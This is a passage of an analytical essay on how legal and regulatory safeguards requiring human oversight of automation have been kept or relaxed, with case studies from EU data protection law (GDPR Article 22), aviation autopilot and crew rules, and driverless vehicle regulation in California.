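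Just before the GDPR took effect, Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, judged Article 22 stronger on paper than its predecessor but doubted it would have much practical effect. In *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, Bygrave later called the GDPR's specific rules on automated decisions "overly narrow and ambiguous" on their own, and suggested that more general legal norms might work better. With so few early cases, it is hard to say whether the rule had lost its force or never had any.

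### France permits automated administration

Article 22 lets a national law authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. In June 2018, forty years after its original ban, France used this provision to let public bodies make individual decisions by algorithm alone. The government wanted to automate routine decisions that officials make in large numbers. A group of senators asked the Constitutional Council, which can strike down a law before it takes effect, to reject the change. They argued that administrators would be giving up their judgement to machines.

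The Council upheld the law because of the conditions attached to it:

- The public body must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and explain its main features if they ask. If it cannot reveal how the algorithm works, for instance for reasons of national security, it cannot let the algorithm decide alone.
- People must be able to appeal to the administration, which cannot decide the appeal by algorithm alone. They can then go to court, and the judge can demand details of the algorithm.
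- The algorithm cannot use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.
- Officials must understand the system well enough to explain in detail how it treated a particular person.

The Council concluded from the last condition that a public body could not rely solely on a program that rewrites its own rules without officials checking and approving the changes. This kept the most opaque forms of machine learning out of fully automated decisions. An official who controls the rules in advance is still responsible for them, so the condition directly addresses the fear the senators raised in 1977.

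Several of these protections have the same weakness as the European rule, because they apply only where no human takes part. In 2018 France introduced a new national system for university admissions, and many universities used formulas to rank applicants before a committee confirmed the list. The Constitutional Council accepted in 2020 that the admissions decisions were not fully automated. But it required universities to publish their criteria afterwards and say how far they had used algorithms.

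### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

A German woman, called OQ in the court papers, could not get a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender her score. She asked SCHUFA for more information and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said the lenders made the decisions. The regional data protection authority took no further action, so she sued it. A court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. It noted that lenders refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor.

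In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The judges were worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant would then have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but the rule would not have required it to explain.

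The Court also settled a long dispute about whether Article 22 prohibits such decisions or only gives people a right they must invoke. Djeffal had pointed out that an organisation that has to comply only when someone objects may break the rule and hope that nobody does. The Court held that the article prohibits these decisions in principle, whether or not the person complains. A credit bureau whose scores lenders follow closely therefore needs one of the three exceptions to produce them. It usually has no contract with the applicant, so it must rely on consent or on a national law. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether the existing German law met the GDPR's requirements, and the Court of Justice left that question for it to decide.

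The rule applies only when a lender "draws strongly" on the score, which leaves lenders some room to avoid it. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers regarded the score as important but seldom decisive on its own. A lender can still take the score outside the rule by showing that it weighs other evidence, but this at least gives it a reason to look at that evidence.

Other courts and regulators have since applied Article 22 to scoring. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions an Austrian ruling of September 2025 that automated credit indicators were unlawful, and a German judgment two months later ordering SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

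### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and lawyers had argued for years about whether this meant an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy as one reason for withholding information.

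In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that a company that makes an automated decision about a customer must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her a complicated formula is not enough. The Court suggested that the company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result. American lenders do not have to provide that information.

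A company that claims trade secrecy must now show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer can see. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

Djeffal suggests that independent oversight may protect taxpayers better than more disclosure when software selects tax returns for closer inspection. Telling people why it picked them could teach others how to cheat, and German tax law keeps such systems secret for that reason. He reads Article 22 as a duty to design each system around the rights it could harm. This allows safeguards that fit each system better, but it also gives organisations more discretion than a fixed list of rights would.

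Individuals, rather than an organised group, brought the cases that led to the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments, which strengthened the rule without changing its wording. The Court of Justice did not need a legislature's agreement, and a single claimant with a good case was enough to get a question before it. The rule became stronger as automated scoring was becoming common, which counts against the claim that acceptance always weakens safeguards.

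### The Uber fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found that Uber's systems had suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently closed accounts over low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

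The authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and published four days later. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022, and the authority says Uber has since stopped it. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. PPC Land calculates that this fine was about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover.

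Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the drivers it suspended over suspected fraud and covers one year of the four. Still, the dispute over permanent deactivations is factual, and an appeal court could reduce or cancel the fine if it accepts Uber's account. By May 2026, courts had annulled or were reviewing close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators had announced.

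Because the Dutch authority found that no human took part, it did not have to decide the harder question of how much human involvement is enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had addressed that question in 2023, in a case brought by other drivers. Uber said its staff had reviewed the deactivations, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal judges did not, because Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic. Their approach requires the company to prove what its reviewers did, rather than just produce a reviewer's signature.

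The fine came six years after the complaint, and the drivers receive none of it. A Swiss group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them. The Dutch authority imposed fines in only 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023. In a survey it published in April 2026, nearly two in five people in the Netherlands did not know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them.

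### Britain replaces the general restriction

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. In 2021 a group of Conservative politicians whom the government had asked for ideas on deregulation recommended removing the article. The government consulted on that proposal, met considerable opposition, and decided to rewrite the rule instead. A Labour government passed the new version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026.

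Before the change, an organisation needed a contract that made the automated decision necessary, a law that authorised it, or explicit consent. An employer that used software to reject job applicants often had difficulty meeting any of these conditions. Now it can generally rely on the same legal grounds as for other uses of personal data, including its own legitimate interests. It must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A restriction close to the old one still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data.

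The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which puts the idea behind the regulators' guidelines into statute. When an organisation judges whether the human involvement was meaningful, it must also consider how far profiling produced the decision. This makes a token signature harder to defend. But a minister can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could weaken the definition without a new Act.

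Ministers argued that the old article was confusing and discouraged organisations from using technology that could make them more productive. They pointed out that the main safeguards remained. Their case did not depend on evidence that automated decisions had become more accurate, so it gives little support to earned relaxation. Critics, including the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, replied that the change moves the burden onto people who may not know enough to object. Organisations formerly had to justify automating a decision first, but now the person affected has to notice the decision, suspect a mistake and ask a human to look at it.

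The practical loss may be smaller than it appears, because the old rule also relied mostly on individuals to act once an exception applied, and a company could often avoid the rule by adding a human reviewer. In December 2025 the European Commission renewed its finding that British law protects personal data well enough for European companies to send data to Britain freely. The larger loss probably comes from new uses, such as automated hiring, that organisations might previously have avoided.

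### The Digital Omnibus and the meaning of "necessary"

The Commission proposed its own changes to Article 22 on 19 November 2025, in a package of amendments to digital laws called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would replace people's "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a list of the situations in which organisations may make them, using the same three grounds of contract, law and explicit consent.

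The new wording may change little by itself. Allowing organisations to automate decisions only in the listed situations still prohibits it in others, as the law already does after SCHUFA. The more important change is that, under the proposal, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

In their 2017 guidelines, by contrast, the regulators had told organisations to consider whether a less intrusive method would work, and had treated automation as unnecessary if an effective one existed. On that view, a bank that could have an employee assess a loan might struggle to rely on the contract exception. The Commission said it wanted to make the law clearer and reduce costs for European businesses. Privacy campaigners objected that "necessary" would then mean little more than "convenient". Their objection is strong for decisions about work or housing,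 where people often cannot go elsewhere, but weaker for a small online loan, which might not be worth offering if an employee had to examine every application.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree before the proposal can become law. PPC Land still described the text of Article 22 as changing in August 2026, and in October Rijo's explainer presented the 2016 wording as the law in force. If the Commission's version had applied between 2018 and 2022, Uber could have argued more easily that its contracts with drivers made automatic deactivation necessary. But it would still have had to provide human intervention to any driver who asked for it.

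## Aircraft autopilots and the pilots who supervise them

The European disputes were often about whether a human had taken part in a decision at all. That question rarely comes up on an airliner, because two pilots sit at the controls and either can switch off the autopilot with a button. Aviation law deals mainly with when pilots may rely on the autopilot, how many pilots there must be, and what they must do while it is on.

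An autopilot compares the aircraft's heading, height and attitude with target values and moves the control surfaces to correct any difference. Simple versions hold the wings level, while an airliner's autopilot can follow a whole route the pilots entered into a computer. A separate autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed. The pilots still talk to air traffic controllers, watch the weather and deal with failures. In cruise they usually have longer to react than the driver of a car with driver-assistance software.

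### Final authority, lookout and minimum heights

American regulations assign responsibility for a flight with no exception for automation. Under *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as necessary to deal with it.

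Pilots must also keep watching for other aircraft while the autopilot flies. On 18 July 1947 an army Black Widow fighter on autopilot hit a small private plane over Wauseon, Ohio, at 220 miles an hour, killing both people in it. The army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction every 15 seconds. He never saw the other plane and learned of the collision only when he got back to base. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), the federal District Court for the Northern District of Ohio said that pilots flying under "robot control" could not avoid the duty to keep a constant lookout. It ordered the government to pay just under $20,000 for the two deaths and the lost plane.

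Another condition set a minimum altitude for using autopilots. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum altitudes for use of autopilot* (2008) banned airlines from using one en route below 500 feet, or below twice the altitude loss listed in the aircraft's flight manual for an autopilot malfunction, whichever was higher. Pilots of an aircraft that might lose 300 feet therefore had to switch off the autopilot by 600 feet, while the limit for an aircraft that might lose only 100 feet was 500 feet.

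The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has loosened this rule in stages. *Minimum Altitudes for Use of Automatic Pilot*, an amendment it proposed in June 1965 as the Federal Aviation Agency, let airlines get permission to use an autopilot all the way to touchdown if they met certain criteria. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Report of the Autopilot Engagement Requirements Working Group* (1993) addressed how to let pilots engage the autopilot lower than the rule then allowed. Its covering letter is on the letterhead of the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest American pilots' union, so the pilots who supervised autopilots apparently helped to loosen the rule. The FAA's *Revision to Minimum Altitudes for the Use of an Autopilot* (1997) then allowed approved autopilots below 500 feet during take-off and the initial climb.

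The government had revised its technical standards for autopilots eight times since 1959 (FAA, 2014), but it had not significantly changed the operating rules on minimum heights for using them for a long time. The new rule took into account what advanced autopilots could do. Older systems kept their existing limits, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, so airlines with old equipment did not benefit from the change.

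### Automatic landing

A pilot landing in fog follows radio beams towards the runway and descends to a "decision height". If the pilot cannot see the runway or its lights at that height, the aircraft must climb away. International rules traditionally divided these approaches into categories by decision height and by how far a pilot must be able to see along the runway.

| Category | Decision height | Minimum visibility along the runway |
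|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet or more | 550 metres |
| II | 100 to 200 feet | 300 metres |
| IIIA | Below 100 feet, or none | 175 metres |
| IIIB | Below 50 feet, or none | 50 metres |
| IIIC | None | None |

Airlines do not use category IIIC, partly because a crew that landed in zero visibility could not find its way to the terminal.

Category III landings usually depend on an automatic landing system, and their limits depend on what happens when part of that system fails. A fail-passive system disconnects without changing the aircraft's path, and the pilot must then land by hand or climb away. A fail-operational system has enough spare equipment to finish the landing after one failure. The Trident, a British airliner of the 1960s, had three autopilot channels, so two that agreed could override a faulty third.

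FAA guidance from 1999 set a decision height of 50 feet for fail-passive landing systems, because the pilot had to see enough to take over if the system disconnected. An aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute is about four seconds from the ground at that height. Crews with a fail-operational system needed no decision height and could land in thicker fog. They instead used an "alert height", often 100 feet or 200 feet (about 17 seconds from the ground at the same descent rate). If a channel failed above the alert height, they climbed away, and if it failed below, they let the rest of the system complete the landing.

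Because human pilots were having roughly one fatal landing accident per million landings, British regulators asked for an automatic landing system that would cause no more than one in ten million. Nobody could test that directly, so engineers calculated the risk from the failure rates of components, and used trials and simulations to estimate where the aircraft would touch down. For example, if each of three channels has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in the last moments of a landing, the chance that two fail together is about 3 × (1/10,000)², or 3 in 100 million, because there are three possible pairs. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, so a design error common to all three channels would invalidate it.

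Airlines also built up experience in clear weather. British European Airways made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight in June 1965, years before airlines used such systems in thick fog. Under the 1999 FAA guidance, an airline introducing a category III system normally first had to complete at least 100 successful landings with it in ordinary service.

Automatic landing is a much clearer case of safeguards being relaxed because the system had earned it than any in the history of arbitration or credit scoring. Regulators stated how safe the system had to be, collected evidence before lowering the limits, and gave the lowest limits only to equipment that could cope with a failure. The relaxation can also be reversed on a single flight, since a crew whose spare channel fails early in the approach must go back to the higher limits. The pilot in command kept final authority throughout.

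### How the flight engineer left the cockpit

Large airliners once carried a flight engineer, who sat behind the two pilots and managed the engines, fuel, electrical systems and cabin pressure. From the late 1940s, American rules required one on aircraft weighing more than 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload in each design.

In August 1980 the FAA approved the new McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80 jet for a crew of two, and the Air Line Pilots Association objected strongly. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981), an agreement with the union averted a walkout on 2 March 1981 and led to a presidential task force. President Reagan appointed its three members three days later and gave them 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the coming generation of jets, including the Boeing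 757 and 767.

The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes how the task force borrowed experts from NASA and the Air Force, rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights and held ten days of public hearings. The union argued that two pilots could be overloaded at the worst moments, that automation was less reliable than manufacturers claimed, and that having a third person watching helped to prevent collisions. It also complained that the FAA had used test pilots instead of ordinary airline pilots and had not measured mental workload. Manufacturers and airlines replied that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others.

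The task force concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that adding a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It reached the same conclusion about the designs of the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310.

Part of its evidence was the record of two-crew jets, which American airlines had flown since the mid-1960s. In 1980 there were more than four million airline passenger flights and no fatal accidents. Two-crew jets made 42% of the scheduled passenger departures, or about 1.7 million flights. That year alone is weak evidence, because 1.7 million flights without a fatal accident is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 1.8 fatal accidents per million flights. Fifteen years of service is better evidence, and the union's side did not dispute that record.

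McLucas and colleagues also noticed that pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two-person crews were as safe, while pilots used to two-person crews did not. Familiarity apparently influenced opinion, as one would expect if acceptance weakens safeguards. But the task force had other evidence, and it could compare both crew sizes because both were already in service.

Automatic monitoring and warning systems also contributed by taking over much of the flight engineer's job of watching gauges. Boeing had already built some 767s with a place for a third crew member, and it converted most of them for two pilots. Flight engineers then gradually disappeared as airlines retired their older jets.

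### One pilot awake

Long flights now carry three or four pilots so that some can sleep. Manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which an aircraft carries two pilots and one flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. The researchers interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots across Europe and ran two simulator experiments. They studied sleepiness and boredom in an Airbus A320 simulator, and normal flight and equipment failures in an A350 simulator.

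Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate equivalent safety. European guidance already lets a pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, but the proposal would leave the other pilot alone for two hours or more. The researchers identified several problems:

- **Incapacity.** In an older experiment, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no monitoring equipment that could match a human colleague. A cabin crew member who looked in every 15 minutes might notice too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.
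- **Sleepiness.** In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.
- **Waking up.** Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after sleep. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can function for only 15 to 30 seconds without oxygen, so a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time.
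- **Mistakes.** One pilot dealing with a simulated medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the error only when the second pilot returned.
- **Toilet breaks.** The pilot flying would have to stay strapped in throughout, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average.

Some results were more favourable. Pilots flying alone in the A320 simulator rated their workload as comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as in normal operations. But few crews took part in the engine fire test, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started.

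The manufacturers had not given EASA's researchers details of the equipment they planned to install, so the researchers could not rule out that future cockpits would solve some of these problems. The researchers asked whether one pilot could match two, and a lack of evidence counted against the change, which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted fewer pilots. The 1981 task force had instead considered two-crew jets that were already flying and asked whether safety justified a third person.

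EASA has since said that new cockpit technology must show a safety benefit in normal two-pilot flights before it will consider reducing crews. Those flights would provide data before anyone removes a pilot. Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that in January 2025 the agency moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. None of the 12 new rulemaking tasks in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* (2026) concerns smaller crews. However, Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation.

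Pilots have organised to keep a second pilot in the cockpit. Their international federation, IFALPA, told the Assembly of the UN's aviation agency that automation can help two pilots but cannot make up for the loss of one. The ITF, a global federation of transport unions, announces in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* that it has joined the campaign. Pilots have jobs at stake, but NASA research that Werfelman (2018) describes supports part of their case. The research compared several crew configurations and found that human adaptability was critical to recovering from abnormal situations, even with a single pilot.

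### The Citation exemptions of 2026

In September 2026 the FAA restored a two-pilot requirement for certain older Cessna Citation business jets. It had exempted some pilots from the requirement, on conditions that included special training and checks. The FAA began a wider review in 2024 after discovering that some organisations were training pilots under other organisations' exemptions. It found incomplete records, training in devices that the exemptions did not allow, and examiners who had falsified records of pilots' checks. According to Ryan (2026), in *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*, the review covered 14 exemption holders. The FAA cancelled or refused to extend 13 of the exemptions because the holders had broken the conditions or had not answered its questions.

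The training requirement was hollowed out: it stayed in the exemptions, but some trainers and examiners ignored it or treated it as a formality. The FAA also compared 18 years of accidents and found that the exempted jets had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as Citations approved for one pilot. It did not have a rate per hour flown, so some of the difference could reflect how much each group flew. The age of the jets may also have contributed. Two industry groups complained that the FAA had given operators no direct notice, and one requested the underlying data.

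In October the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, supported looking for a way to let pilots fly these jets alone again. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*, reports that operators might have to show equivalent safety through more training and possibly changes to the aircraft. The industry would then have to justify single-pilot flying a second time, with evidence about the training and any changes to the aircraft.

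### The manual skill that pilots lose

Pilots have kept the legal authority to take over from the autopilot, but it is useful only if they can still fly well by hand. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers who automate routine work leave people to handle the unusual cases but take away the practice they need to do so.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use in routine and abnormal situations, graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about. Most pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track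 of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while supervising the automation tended to retain these skills better. But the researchers tested each pilot at only one point in a career, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost.

A larger study, *Flying the Needles* by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016), also found weaker hand-flying. Its 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in simulators, and long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice mattered more than how long ago a pilot had finished flight school. Skills that depend on recent practice can probably be restored, but airlines have to make time for pilots to practice.

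In January 2013 the FAA warned airlines that flight data showed an increase in errors during manual flying. It said that continuous use of automation could reduce a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and it encouraged but did not require airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable.

Six months later, Asiana Airlines flight 214 hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 307 people on board died. The radio guide to the correct descent path was out of service, so the crew were making a visual approach. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot flying had changed the autopilot's mode and then pulled the throttles back. He did not realise that this left the autothrottle in a mode that no longer controlled speed. The aircraft should have been flying at 137 knots but slowed to about 103. None of the three pilots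 in the cockpit corrected the speed in time.

The Board blamed the crew's handling of the descent, their failure to monitor the speed and their late decision to abandon the landing. It also cited the complexity of the automation, gaps in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, and probable fatigue. Asiana had encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and the Board recommended more manual flying. The crash is evidence that the pilot lacked manual skill and also misunderstood the automation. More manual flying would only partly fix that misunderstanding.

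Regulators have since used periodic simulator sessions to replace part of the practice that pilots used to get on ordinary flights. A rule the FAA adopted in November 2013, after a fatal crash near Buffalo, required airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand at low speed, cope with unreliable speed readings and recover from extreme positions. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

### A weaker backup in a safer system

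Flying became far safer during the same decades. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Their figures end before several serious crashes in late 2024 and 2025, but those would not reverse a fall of that size. Automation explains only part of it, since engines, ground-collision warnings, air traffic control and training also improved.

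The overall risk can fall even as pilots get worse at taking over. To use invented numbers, suppose that automation once left pilots with a dangerous problem on one flight in 1,000, and that they failed to solve one in 10,000 of those problems. That would cause one accident per 10 million flights. If better automation cuts such problems to one flight in 100,000, but pilots who are out of practice fail to solve one in 1,000 of them, the rate drops to one accident per 100 million flights. Passengers are then ten times safer, even though pilots are ten times more likely to fail when they have to take over.

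Relying on pilots as a safeguard works only while dangerous problems stay rare. A new automatic function on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. The safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react quickly, but Boeing had not tested them in the conditions they would actually face. Crews did not manage to save two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not properly considered how several simultaneous alarms would affect the crew.

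Accident statistics are a poor way to detect this kind of weakness because they mostly cover flights on which the automation worked. Regulators could instead monitor how often and how well pilots fly by hand. In January 2016 the US transport department's inspector general reported that airline pilots used automation for about 90% of flight time, and that the FAA could not say how often they flew by hand.

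## Driverless cars and the requirement of a human driver

Every airliner still has pilots, but people in several American cities now ride in taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which sets common rules for most of Europe and many countries elsewhere, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. The same article also covers people guiding animals, so it was hardly meant to restrain computers, but it became an important legal safeguard once cars could steer themselves.

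### Two amendments to the Vienna Convention

An amendment that took effect in March 2016 accepted automation as long as the vehicle still had a human driver. Under the amendment, a system that steers or brakes is compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets the United Nations' technical rules for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

Article 34 bis, in force since 14 July 2022, goes much further. The requirement of a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any international ones that apply, and national law on how such vehicles operate. The article applies only in the country whose rules the system meets, so a country that allows driverless cars cannot oblige its neighbours to admit them. The UK government (2021) told Parliament that this "deeming" would allow automated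 vehicles while respecting the substance of the Convention.

That description is generous, because although the 1968 wording is intact, a country can now satisfy it without a human driver. Only six years earlier, governments had accepted automation on the condition that there was a human driver. When UNECE (2020), the UN's economic commission for Europe, published the proposal, hardly any driverless cars were carrying the public, so a proven record had little to do with the change. Instead, national approval of the system seems to have replaced the driver as the safeguard. How much protection that gives depends on each country's rules.

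The United States never joined the 1968 Convention, but it belongs to the 1949 Geneva convention, which also requires a driver. On one reading set out in *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate counts as a driver, so some automated vehicles would not have one. American states allowed automated vehicles despite this possible conflict.

### California's permits

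In 2012, California's legislature allowed companies to test automated cars on public roads with a driver at the wheel. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued detailed rules in 2014 and added permits for cars without a driver in April 2018. It rewrote the rules in April 2026. The table draws mainly on the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

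| Step | What the 2018 rules required | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Trained test drivers with good driving records; crash reports; yearly reports of disengagements | Other safety reports replace disengagement reports |
| Testing without a driver | A description of the conditions the car can handle, a plan for dealing with the police, and a link to a remote operator | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver must come first |
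| Use by the public | The company's certificate that the car can obey traffic law | 50,000 miles of driverless testing must come first |
| Paid rides without a driver | A further permit from the state's utilities commission | Nothing |

A disengagement happened when the system failed or when the test driver took over for safety. Newspapers ranked companies by how rarely this happened, although a cautious driver or a difficult route could make a good system look bad. For 2019 the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles. That was a lower rate than Waymo's, but Waymo had driven more than ten times as far in California and was carrying some passengers without a driver in Arizona. The duty to report applied only to test vehicles, so it ended when a company's cars entered public service.

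Companies must now report system failures, mileage and cars stuck in traffic during both tests and public service. They must also report hard braking during tests. This reporting is mostly a better safeguard than the one it replaced. However, a test driver's intervention now counts only if it responds to a system failure. If a driver takes over because the car has misjudged a cyclist, but nothing has malfunctioned, the incident may not appear in the figures.

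The new 50,000-mile minimum is a weak test by itself. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.19 per 50,000 miles. A car as dangerous as the average human driver would have an 83% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash, and a car five times as dangerous would have a 39% chance. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the "safety case" that companies must also prepare. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the safety case as a structured demonstration that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The engineers who certified automatic landing had a similar problem, and relied on calculation as well as trials.

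For paid rides, the utilities commission reviews a company's plan for keeping passengers safe. Waymo submitted an updated plan when it expanded its service area and introduced a new vehicle (CPUC, 2026).

Human override has moved from the car to remote staff, who can advise a car that is stuck. Under the 2026 rules, they must be able to immobilise it and answer the emergency services within 30 seconds. The need for these requirements was clear during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes.

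### Cruise loses its permits

In August 2023 the utilities commission let Cruise, owned by General Motors, run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal power was to suspend or revoke a permit. Instead of doing either, it got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In its order, the DMV said that Cruise had not disclosed the attempt to pull over when the company met with the department the day after the crash. The DMV had learned of it from another government agency.

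Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, according to GM Authority's *California suspends GM's Cruise driverless operations in San Francisco* (2023), but it never regained permission to run them without one. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in late 2024. The state could evidently withdraw its permission, and the company did not survive this. But for part of the three weeks after the crash, the DMV relied on an incomplete account from the company it was supposed to supervise. Cruise also had only a few hundred cars in the city, so few people depended on them.

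### Waymo's cars leave the freeways

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, was a harder test because it was carrying more than a million passengers a month in California by September 2025. That November it opened freeway trips to the public. It paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. Waymo issued a recall, and the trips resumed later that year.

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, which it called an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*,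 2026). Waymo said the incident on Route 101 had caused no collision or injury. It also stopped freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority, but kept its service on city streets.

The DMV acted within a week this time, even though far more people used the service. The 2026 rules had given it the power to restrict where, when and how many cars a company runs, so it did not have to choose between closing the whole service and asking the company to limit it voluntarily. Waymo's earlier fix had evidently not been enough, and the company must now show that its cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before it returns to the freeways.

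### Trucks without drivers

The 2026 rules also opened California's roads to driverless heavy trucks, after 500,000 miles of testing at each stage. Truck drivers are well organised, and their union has fought the change. The legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to keep a trained human in such trucks, but the governor vetoed both. In August 2026 the Teamsters (2026) announced a lawsuit arguing that the DMV's procedure was so flawed that it must repeal the new rules. Through a similar campaign, airline pilots have so far kept two people in the cockpit. The truckers' failure to date counts against the prediction that safeguards last where they benefit an organised group, although the trucking companies opposing them are organised too.

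### Tesla and the driver's attention

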